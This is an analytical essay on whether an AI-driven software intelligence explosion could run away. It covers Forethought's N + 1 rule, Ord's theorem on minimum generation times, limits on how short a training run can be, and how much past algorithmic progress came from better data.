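The N + 1 rule applies only if the loop accelerates. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tentatively estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that today's loop does not accelerate on its own. For it to accelerate, each one-unit rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the actual gain at about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, although it has been increasing. The estimate covers research that humans still partly do, so it does not show what N would be after full automation.

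The formula also assumes that research stops while a model is in training, though Forethought acknowledges that the two overlap in practice. Overlap lets a company release models more often, but new ideas still have to wait for a training run. If three-month runs follow one another without a break, an idea found just after one run starts will not be in a finished model for almost six months. The formula probably overstates the delay while research takes much longer than training, as it does now, but the overstatement would shrink as training took up more of the cycle.

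The same reasoning applies to any other step that must happen before training can start. Suppose that each new model needs new training data, and that a doubling of software can halve the time it takes to produce that data. Then the company must use two doublings for speed each time the pace doubles, and N becomes N + 2. Forethought reached a similar conclusion about data in September 2026, arguing that AI would have to create better data than any that exists, which would slow the explosion without stopping it. The assumption that software improvements can reliably shorten the step is much less certain for data production than for training.

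For training itself, the rule holds only if any gain in efficiency can shorten the run. Training updates the model many times, and each update starts from the result of the previous one. Halving the number of updates halves the length of the run, but reducing the computation per update saves time only if the chips can also finish each update sooner. They cannot always do so, because they must constantly exchange results. Forethought warns that retraining could slow the explosion much more if companies cannot spread training over enough chips.

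If it takes m doublings of software to halve the length of a training run, N in the formula becomes N + m. If m is 3, N in the middle case rises from 5 to 8, and the explosion takes about 56 per cent longer. The value of m would probably rise as runs got shorter because, as Ord argues, training time is likely to reach a minimum.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) offers an independent way to see what happens if the delay stops shrinking. In its model, an improvement in AI raises the productivity of AI research only after a delay, which includes the time to train and test the successor. A "reproduction number" measures the strength of this feedback relative to the rate at which research becomes harder. A small gain leads to larger gains in later cycles if the number is above 1, but its effect dies away if the number is below 1.

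The length of the delay does not affect the reproduction number, so slow training cannot turn a loop that amplifies gains into one that damps them. This supports Forethought's claim that retraining does not block the explosion. But the delay does limit how fast a gain can grow. However quickly research proceeds, the growth rate cannot exceed

ln(reproduction number) / delay

Each cycle multiplies an extra gain by the reproduction number. If that number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can at most double every six months. The company can raise that limit only by shortening the cycle or strengthening the feedback.

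Progress can still be very fast with a fixed delay if each cycle brings enough improvement. Burtsev sets the delay at half a year and varies the strength of the feedback. Without feedback, going from AI with broad human-level competence to AI far beyond it takes 72 years. With the strongest feedback, it takes 0.45 years, less than one delay. These figures are illustrative, and no data yet establish how strong the feedback is. But they show that an explosion can be short in calendar time even if training runs don't keep getting shorter.

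Whether the delay is 20 per cent or threefold depends mainly on how long training runs will be at full automation, which is harder to judge. Until recently, runs were getting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, written when Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 were among the largest models, estimates that their length grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. On that trend, the longest runs would last a year by around 2029, with a 90 per cent range of 2026 to 2036. Epoch AI estimated the trend by fitting a line to the logarithm of training time against each model's publication date.

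The 20 per cent figure requires the opposite. But longer runs have been a way to put more computation into each model, and they become less attractive as software improves faster. If training efficiency doubled every month, a three-month run would end with methods only an eighth as efficient as the newest ones. A company would then have a strong reason to train for less time and start again sooner.

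Whether a company would shorten its training runs before full automation depends on how gradually the acceleration arrives. METR estimated that Anthropic was already improving its models at twice the earlier pace while humans still did part of the research, which fits a gradual acceleration better than a sudden one. The estimate does not show that training runs have become shorter. A company that reached full automation with 100-day runs could still cut them to ten days, but that would use up more than three doublings of training efficiency without making its AI more capable.

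## Why the time per generation decides whether growth can run away

The N + 1 rule assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter for as long as software improves. The generation time is the time from one AI system to the better successor it helped build. But Ord showed in August 2026 that if the generation time has a minimum, growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however large the improvement in each generation, although it can still be faster than exponential.

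### Two kinds of faster-than-exponential growth

In exponential growth, software improves by the same percentage every month. Growth is faster than exponential if that percentage keeps rising. Under the growth law, a rising percentage always leads to infinity at a finite date, because the law is a power law. With N again standing for the number of doublings of software needed to double the pace of progress, it becomes

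dS/dt = constant × S^(1 + 1/N)

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec solved an equation of this form and found that the quantity reaches infinity for every positive N. It does so after N units of time, where one unit is how long software would take to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) at its starting pace, so a larger N delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it.

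Slightly weaker feedback has a different result. Moravec also tried

dS/dt = S × (1 + log S)

The percentage growth rate still rises without limit, but S grows as a double exponential, e^(e^t − 1), which is finite at every date. After five units of time, software has grown by a factor of 148 under ordinary exponential growth and 10^64 under the double exponential, while the power law with N = 5 has reached infinity.

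Ord gives a general test. If software improves at a rate f(S), the climb from S to S + dS takes a time of dS/f(S). Adding up these times from the starting level S₀ to infinity gives an integral, and software reaches infinity at a finite date only if the integral is finite:

∫ dS/f(S) < ∞, from S₀ to infinity

Power laws with an exponent above 1 pass this test, but S log S fails it. S log S could arise if S were the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to log S because they learned a little from one another. Ord concedes that few equations lie between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, and that modest diminishing returns would push growth out of that range. With a delay in the loop, however, this intermediate growth becomes the normal case.

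### Early models with no delay

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, published one of the first mathematical models of an intelligence explosion. He assumed that a fixed annual budget buys computers able to do the work of computer scientists, and that the price of computing falls at a rate proportional to the size of the whole research community, human and artificial. Let c be the size of that community, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the annual budget. Then

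dc/dt = R × x

d(log x)/dt = A × c

Solomonoff set the constant A so that human researchers alone halve the price of computing every four years. More artificial researchers make computing cheaper, so the same budget buys still more researchers. He calculated that with a budget of 10 million dollars a year, the community would become infinite in about 11 years. Ten times the budget would cut this to about four and a half years, and a tenth of the budget would lengthen it to a little over 21. He estimated that the 11 years would start in about 2025. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought the community was very likely to grow at least a hundredfold.

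Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the weakest feedback that would still produce an infinity. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, and that computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. Speed then soon becomes infinite. He judged these assumptions too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. Growth is exponential if computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge. But if computing power rises with the square of knowledge, because both the speed and the number of computers increase, growth again reaches infinity.

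In all these equations, an improvement speeds up research immediately. This simplification is reasonable when the actual delay is short compared with the timescale of growth, but much less so for AI models that take months to train.

### The theorem

Ord replaces continuous improvement with steps. Let S_n be the level of software after n generations, ΔS_n the improvement in generation n, and T_n the time that generation takes. Each improvement can be as large as one likes, provided it is finite. The theorem is:

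Software reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if ΣT_n converges and ΣΔS_n diverges to infinity.

For growth to run away, infinitely many generations must fit into a finite time, and their improvements must add up to more than any fixed amount. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so software is still finite on that date. If the improvements add up to a finite total, software can never rise by more than that total, even after infinitely many generations. Together the conditions are also sufficient, because all the generations then finish by the date ΣT_n, and software passes every finite level before that date.

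The examples below start with software at a level of 1.

| Length of generation n | Improvement per generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | × 10 | 10^4 after 360 days and 10^40 after 3,600 days, but never infinite |
| 90 days | × 10, then × 100, then × 1,000, and so on | 10^10 after 360 days and 10^820 after 3,600 days, but never infinite |
| 1/n years | any finite amount | about 12,000 generations in the first ten years, but never infinite |
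| 1/2^n years | + 1 | infinite after one year |
| 1/2^n years | + 1/2^n | never rises by more than 1 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in how fast the time per generation shrinks. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows slowly but eventually exceeds any number, whereas 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1. If generation times follow the second series, adding the same small amount each generation is enough to reach infinity in a finite time.

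The result also holds without discrete steps. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves this for a version of the growth law in which research is continuous but each improvement reaches the AI workforce only after a fixed delay. Software then stays finite at every date for any value of r, whereas with zero delay and r above 1 it reaches infinity at a finite date. Software also stays finite in a version where new ideas arrive at random.

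### Doubling time is a different quantity

Forecasts of an explosion usually track the doubling time, the time software takes to double. It combines the length of a generation with the size of the improvement:

doubling time = T_n / log₂(S_n / S_(n−1))

In the first row of the table, software doubles every 27 days. In the second row, the doubling time falls from 27 days in the first generation to 14 in the second and 2.7 in the tenth, and it keeps falling towards zero. It falls because each generation contains more doublings than the one before but still takes 90 days. Software therefore does not reach infinity in a finite time, though a forecaster who saw only the doubling times might expect it to.

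The same confusion can affect Solomonoff's model. Ord presents a simplified version in which faster computers speed up the AI researchers who design the next computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

This satisfies the theorem because each doubling is a complete generation, so the time per generation keeps halving. In Solomonoff's own equations, the time it takes for the price of computing to halve keeps shrinking, and no term represents the time needed to design and build new machines. The conclusion applies to real chips only if factories speed up as much as the researchers do, which Ord considers impractical.

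### What the N + 1 rule requires

Forethought's N + 1 rule passes Ord's test. With N at 5, a sixth of software progress goes into shorter training runs, and each doubling of software takes about 89 per cent as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore take only about nine times as long as the first, so under the rule software becomes infinite in a finite time.

For growth to run away, training runs must keep getting shorter as software improves. If a run takes 90 days at first, it must take nine days after 20 doublings of software, about two hours after 60 and seven seconds after 120. If runs cannot become shorter than some fixed time, however brief, the sum of their durations no longer converges, and software does not become infinite in a finite time.

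A minimum length for training runs has more effect in aggressive cases, where r stays high for many doublings and runs must keep getting shorter under the rule. In the middle case of Forethought's August 2025 forecast, progress speeds up so little before it nears the ceiling that runs need to become only about a tenth shorter than at the start.

### Growth with a minimum generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero, and describes how an explosion might unfold if they can't. At first, humans do most of the research and software grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster machine pace. Software then approaches a ceiling and levels off.

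Suppose that every generation doubles software, the first takes 360 days, and each one is 10 per cent shorter than the last. If generations can keep getting shorter without limit, software reaches infinity on day 3,600. If no generation can take less than 30 days, the first 24 generations are unchanged. They last about 3,313 days, or nine years, and improve software 17-million-fold. After that, software doubles every 30 days, so its growth is exponential and it stays finite. By day 3,600 it has improved about nine-billion-fold.

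Growth becomes exponential again in the third phase because Ord assumes that each generation improves software by the same factor, though he allows for other possibilities. Under the growth law, with r constant and above 1, the factor would keep increasing. By the definition of r, if one generation achieves m doublings, the larger workforce can achieve about r × m in the next. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, the logarithm of software then grows, in the long run, by a factor of r with every delay.

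Consider a case where r is 1.2, each generation takes 90 days, and the first generation doubles software once. The second then brings 1.2 doublings, the third 1.44 and the tenth more than five. After ten generations, or 900 days, software has doubled 26 times, compared with ten times if every generation had brought one doubling. A minimum generation time therefore prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth stops accelerating only if the improvement per generation also stops increasing.

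This result is consistent with Burtsev's limit on the speed of the loop, which is the logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the delay. In the delayed growth law, the reproduction number equals r. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so exponential growth on that scale corresponds to double exponential growth in S.

The acceleration may end because good ideas run out. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as AI approaches the limit of what the current approach can achieve, and the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. A new architecture could move that limit. Ord lists training data among the possible ceilings, because existing data leaves out much knowledge that nobody has put into words. An AI could then be highly intelligent but still lack skills it had no way to learn. Ord adds that increasing effective compute might not help if no verifier could score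 the AI's attempts at those skills.

### Does it matter that software never reaches infinity?

A defender of the continuous models can reply that nobody expected a literal infinity and that a long enough period of very fast growth would matter just as much. Ord largely accepts this. Exponential growth describes the early spread of an animal population well, even though no population grows exponentially forever. A power law could likewise describe an intelligence explosion well until it neared some limit.

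The theorem is a poor guide to how fast software improves over any particular period. One of Ord's own examples shows this if we measure time in years and start software at S = 1. In one loop, generation n takes 1/n years and multiplies S by 2^S. S never reaches infinity, but after four generations, just over two years, it is a number with 620 digits. In the other loop, generation n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to S. S reaches infinity after about 100.6 years, but after 50 years it is still only about 70. The first loop is therefore the greater concern for the next few decades.

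The reply is therefore right about infinity, but generation time still matters, because a minimum generation time slows growth early if the loop reaches it early. In the example with doublings above, a minimum of 180 days instead of 30 would apply after seven generations, when software had improved only 128-fold. Software would then double about twice a year. A forecaster needs to know how short generations can get and how much each of the shortest ones can still improve software.

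Even a steady speed-up could be dangerous. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026) summarises an interview in which Ord says that the feedback loop will probably not cause an intelligence explosion, but that even a temporary acceleration would carry serious risks. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, he points out, each year would bring a decade of progress. Society could miss the small failures that usually lead to regulation or better safety measures, and a company slightly ahead of its rivals could gain a lead worth many years of ordinary progress.

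### Fast loops that skip retraining

The loops Ord describes take anywhere from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines, to months for better pre-training, to seconds for a better scaffold, the program around a model that gives it instructions and tools. An AI that rewrites its own scaffold could go through thousands of generations in the time a company takes to train one new model.

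Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly, because the model inside the scaffold stays the same. They may come close to satisfying the theorem's condition on time but fail its condition on improvements. If each rewrite helps half as much as the previous one, the total gain cannot exceed twice the gain from the first rewrite, however fast the rewrites come.

This is Ord's judgement, and he doesn't measure how much a fixed model can gain in this way. Fast loops could matter a great deal before they run out, especially if they include fine-tuning and cheaper ways of running models. Each newly trained model would probably also have new room for improvement. Software would then improve quickly soon after each training run and more slowly until the next, so the slow loop would still determine the rate of progress over several generations.

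### Measuring generation time

Past growth can't settle which kind of explosion is under way. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, the data might seem to fit a power law that predicts infinite ability in finite time. They would also fit a monthly rate that keeps rising by ten percentage points, in which case ability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never become infinite. Ord therefore treats evidence of accelerating returns over a limited range as useful but weak. It also helps to know how quickly generation times are falling and how much further they can fall.

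He suggests that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning with verifiers. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, also lists the time per generation among the factors that sustained acceleration depends on.

Release dates are a poor measure of the time per generation. A company could release a new model every six weeks by staggering two three-month training runs on separate chips, but each improvement would still take at least three months to reach the AI researchers.

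## How short a training run can become

The minimum length of a generation depends largely on how fast a company can train a new model. The lengths of past training runs are a poor guide to this minimum, because until recently companies had reasons to make their runs longer.

### How long runs take now

Chan and colleagues estimate that current training runs take three months or more. They rely on Epoch AI, which fitted its trend to 38 language models, each among the five largest by training computation when it came out. Epoch AI's broader data since 2010 show training time growing more slowly, by a factor of about 1.2 a year. Neither series separates out reinforcement learning, and there seems to be no public estimate of how long that stage takes at a leading company.

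Beyond a certain length, a run isn't worth its time. A company that starts early trains with older methods and older chips, while one that starts late has better ones but less time to use them. Suppose that a model must be ready by a fixed date and that methods and chips together improve at a rate g. A run of length T then achieves an amount of effective training proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

The longest sensible training run lasts 1/g, where g is the combined exponential growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and computing power per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and computing power per dollar grows 1.35-fold. These estimates make g about 1.4 per year, so the longest sensible run is about 8.6 months.

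In a software intelligence explosion, g would be much larger. With hardware held constant, 1/g is about 1.44 times software's doubling time. If software doubled every month, as at the start of Forethought's spreadsheet simulation, no run should last more than about 44 days. If it doubled every 11 days, the limit would be 16 days.

### How much computation a new model needs

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That total includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. The 2025 models of a software intelligence explosion assumed far larger runs. The *AI 2027* scenario has data centres that can train a model with 10^28 operations, and Forethought's simulation begins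 just after a run of 10^29.

The smaller figure makes short runs much easier. An Nvidia H100, a common unit for measuring AI hardware, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and training might use 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 32,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, and 100,000 would do so in 29 days. The Colossus 1 data centre had about 100,000 when it opened in August 2024. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has since doubled every seven months, which implies the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s by December 2026. A company that spends three months on a run of 10^26 operations is probably using most of its chips for something else.

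Kaplan's statement has exceptions, and the exceptions may be the models that matter most here. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that Anthropic's next large model will take about 1.5 × 10^27. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. No current model can replace every researcher at an AI company, so the first one that can may need far more computation.

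Still, if the first fully automated company had enough chips to perform 10^29 operations in 100 days, it could perform 10^26, a thousandth as many, in about two and a half hours. It could not train a model that quickly, however, because much of training has to happen in sequence.

### Steps that cannot happen at the same time

At each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and update the model, and the next step has to wait for that update. If D is the number of tokens in the training data and B is the number in each batch, the number of steps is

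K = D/B

With more chips, a company can use larger batches and take fewer steps. But much of the information in a very large batch is redundant, so the model needs more data to reach the same quality. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe this cost with the equation

D = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

Here D_min is the least data that can reach a given quality. B_crit is the critical batch size, at which the model needs twice that much. Dividing both sides by B gives

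K = D_min/B + D_min/B_crit

Larger batches shrink the first term but not the second, so a company can't reduce the number of steps below D_min/B_crit, however many chips it has.

Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of small language models and found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, regardless of model size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) likewise finds that the number of steps needed to reach a given quality depends mostly on data and very little on model size. A run with 100 times as much data therefore needs only about ten times as many steps, if the company has enough chips for the larger batches.

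Better methods can reduce the number of training steps further. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that the critical batch size is close to zero when training begins, rises quickly and then levels off. By starting with small batches and enlarging them during the run, the researchers trained the one-billion-parameter OLMo model in 43 per cent fewer steps, with a slightly better result.

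Each step also takes a minimum amount of time. A batch must pass through the network's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and the chips must exchange results along the way. If a company splits the batch among many copies of the model, each copy must receive about two numbers per parameter at every step, however little of the batch it handles. Adding chips reduces the arithmetic each copy does but not the data it must receive, so eventually the chips spend most of their time waiting.

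*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates how large a three-month run can be under these constraints. With the usual links between chips, efficiency starts to fall at about 10^28 operations. The fastest links then available would raise that threshold to about 10^30. Above about 10^31, the delays alone would make the run last more than three months. These estimates come from a simplified theoretical model and assume 2024's algorithms. Larger batches, or networks with fewer and wider layers, would allow bigger runs.

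### An example with a million chips

The example assumes a cluster of a million H100s, which can perform 4 × 10^20 useful operations per second. The model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, and each token takes six operations per parameter. The batch size is 22.91 × D_min^0.47 tokens, a formula that Bergsma and colleagues quote from earlier work. At that batch size, training needs 20 per cent more data than the minimum, D_min. The last column assumes that every step takes at least one second.

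| Operations before the extra data | Parameters | Minimum data | Steps | Time for the arithmetic | Time for the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion tokens | 560,000 | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 10^29 | 29 trillion | 580 trillion tokens | 3.5 million | 9.5 years | 40 days |

A run takes at least as long as the longer of the two times. For the smaller model, the steps already take longer than the arithmetic, and more chips would help only by making larger batches possible. The larger model is limited by the number of chips, since performing 10^29 operations in 100 days would take about 29 million H100s. If the computing power of the largest data centre keeps doubling every seven months, one site will have that much in about 2029.

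One second per step is an assumption, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limit gives similar times. In runs like these, the number of steps grows roughly with the number of operations to the power of 0.27. Scaling down their three months for 10^31 operations by that rule gives about four days for 10^26 and 27 days for 10^29. Both calculations extrapolate far beyond the evidence, since the batch-size formula comes from a model with only 302 million parameters.

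A company could save more time by using even larger batches. Using twice the minimum data, instead of 20 per cent more than the minimum, would cut the number of steps to a third. Bergsma and colleagues also find that when speed matters, a smaller model trained on more data can beat a larger one trained on less. Both methods require more data, which is a problem if good data is already scarce.

The limit on steps also weakens the N + 1 rule. While the amount of arithmetic determines the length of a run, one doubling of training efficiency can halve it. Once the number of steps determines the length, halving the computation reduces data by about 30 per cent but steps by only about 17 per cent, so it takes nearly four doublings to halve the run. With N at 5, the pace of progress would double after about nine doublings of software instead of six, and the explosion would take about 70 per cent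 longer than without retraining. Methods that enlarge the critical batch size would reduce this delay.

### What a ten-day minimum would mean

Suppose that training runs last 90 days at full automation and cannot take less than ten. If the company trains models back to back while research continues, it can finish a new one every 90 days at first and eventually every ten, which is nine times as often. Further software progress can't shorten that interval.

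If research and training take turns, the cycle has more room to speed up. A cycle with 12 months of research and three of training lasts about 450 days. Making both parts nine times as fast shortens it to 50 days, and training takes ten of them. Faster research can then reduce the other 40, but even instant research would leave a ten-day cycle, 45 times as fast as the original.

Under the N + 1 rule with N at 5, reaching the ninefold point would take about 19 doublings of software, a 500,000-fold improvement. A company could therefore make enormous progress before it reached the minimum.

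A minimum training time is a bigger problem for forecasts that start with a large speed-up. About 46 per cent of the random draws in Forethought's August 2025 forecast have an initial speed-up above nine. If training runs had shortened in proportion, they would already last less than ten days when the simulation begins. With a ten-day minimum, those starting speeds would require larger gains from each new model or more progress from improvements that don't need retraining.

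### Improving a model without a full run

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could avoid long training runs by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, but they say it is unclear how far this can go. The best evidence comes from comparing pre-training loss with overall ability. Kaplan explains that this loss measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning begins. A lower loss is better, and later training doesn't affect it. The table uses figures from Kaplan's article, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The two companies measure loss differently, so their values are not comparable.

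| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss but scores only ten points above GPT-4o. In this period, post-training evidently raised OpenAI's scores more than better pre-training did. Epoch AI also finds that the best models' scores on its own capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies began to emphasise reinforcement learning, though the timing alone doesn't prove a connection.

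These figures don't clearly show where the gains flatten. The step from o1 to o3 is less than half as large as the one before it, but the second Claude step is larger than the first. Post-training also didn't obviously shorten the time between generations. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, and 11 months is long enough for three full training runs in a row. OpenAI presumably spent some of that time inventing the method, which a company has to do only once.

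A company can also continue the pre-training of an existing model. Bergsma and colleagues fit a standard formula for how loss falls with the number of parameters, P, and the amount of data, D:

loss = E + a/P^0.313 + b/D^0.282

E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and a and b are constants. Further training of the same network shrinks only the last term. In a model with the most efficient balance of size and data, that term makes up about 53 per cent of the loss that scaling could remove. Training such a model on eight times as much data lowers the loss as much as a new, balanced run with about six times the original computation. Using 64 times as much data matches a balanced run with only about 21 times the computation, and no amount of data matches one with more than about 150 times. The formula comes from small models and assumes a constant supply of fresh text, but it suggests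 that a company can reuse a model's weights for some time before the network's size becomes a serious constraint.

Nesov thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI already continue pre-training in this way, and guesses that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. However, he estimates that pre-training methods that became available in 2026 are worth about as much as tripling the computation, and that a company gets the full benefit only by training a new base model rather than reusing an old one.

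Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model usually comes close to the larger one's ability and costs less to run, so distillation adds AI researchers without making the best of them more capable. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. If that whole saving went into extra researchers, and p were 0.3, research would become 1.9 to 7.7 times as fast. But part of the fall comes from better chips and part from newly trained models, so a company that did no retraining would gain less.

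Quantisation needs little or no training, but it has a fixed limit because no number can take less than one bit. Nesov writes that going from 16 bits per number to eight usually doubles the speed of older Nvidia chips and makes Nvidia's Rubin chips 4.4 times as fast. Going to four bits would save more.

Better tools and prompts can help within hours, though Ord expects those gains to run out soonest. Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates of r leave out tools and post-training, so the true returns to research could be higher than estimated.

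## How much past software progress came from human data

How far r would fall if human data stopped improving depends on how much past software progress came from text, demonstrations and other material made by people.

### Measuring a gain in efficiency

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less computation a new method needs to reach the same level of ability. An early example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), tracked the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

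Language models are harder to compare, because few of them take the same tests and most tests soon become too easy. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assume that

ability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here k measures how much ability rises with more computation, and b measures the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from models of different sizes within one family, which share the same algorithms and data. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averages 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

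The estimate depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4 a year, the Llama 3.1 models give 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys estimates of this kind and gives a best guess of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

Like S in the growth law, b combines the effects of algorithms and data, so better training text raises it as a better architecture would. AI-generated data can also make a model look more efficient than it is, because the usual totals leave out the computation used for the model that produced the data. DistilBERT, distilled from a larger model called BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's ability with 3 per cent of the training computation. Ho and colleagues exclude such distilled models, but many other models train partly on AI-written text.

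### Old and new data compared

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data explains most past software progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge offers his claim as a judgement from experience and proposes testing it by training old and new architectures on old and new data, with the same computation each time.

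Patel and Han ran a test of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and uses more sophisticated filtering. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, the newest data reduced the computation needed 12-fold and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Measured in doublings, about two-thirds of the gain came from data.

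That share is only approximate. If the two gains were independent, they would combine to 44-fold, but the newest recipe on the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest recipe on the oldest data. The gains overlap, so data's share depends on which improvement is counted first. It also depends on the benchmarks, most of which are multiple-choice questions in English. The Pile, a dataset that includes code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText, but a programming test might well have reversed that order.

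These runs were also tiny, at a ten-millionth of the 10^26 operations that a leading model might use today. Data still matters in larger runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens from each of three web datasets, using about 5 × 10^22 operations per model. The average scores were 53.2, 57.0 and 60.1, a wider spread than the gain from the architectural change that the paper studies.

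But filtering becomes less useful as computation grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on samples of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, with and without standard filters. On a sample of 670 million tokens, most of the filters helped the smallest models, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best without a filter if trained for long enough. Mohri and colleagues project that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter could become best at about 10^30 operations. That is ten times the computation of the initial run in Forethought's spreadsheet simulation, so filtering would probably still help at the start of an explosion.

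### Gains that depend on scale

Some improvements save more computation in large training runs than in small ones. If these improvements produced much of the past software progress, progress would slow when computing power stopped growing, even with plenty of good data.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of a 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They first removed newer features from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Most features each saved less than half the computation. All the changes together, including the switch to Transformers from an older type of network, the LSTM, made training only 7.9 times as efficient.

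Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, about the trend for notable models in 2023, they can account for a 3,360-fold gain. Two scale-dependent changes, the switch to Transformers and a better division of computation between larger models and more data, supplied about 1,300-fold of this gain, or 88 per cent counted in doublings.

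The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long. The study also provides little evidence about data, because it measures how well models predict text, and such measurements are hard to compare between models trained on different datasets. For data it relies on earlier work, which found that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. This doesn't contradict Patel and Han's 12-fold gain, because they measured benchmark scores and included newer datasets.

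Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the study to estimate how much progress would have occurred if training computation had not grown. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold as training runs grew, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 operations, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, a one-time change.

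Forethought had already allowed for this effect in its August 2025 forecast by comparing two estimates of how quickly image classifiers became more efficient. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* used models trained with increasing amounts of computation and found that efficiency doubled every nine months. The AlexNet study, which held ability fixed, found a doubling time of 16 months. Forethought attributes the difference to growing hardware and multiplies r by 9/16, which lowers it from 3 to about 1.7.

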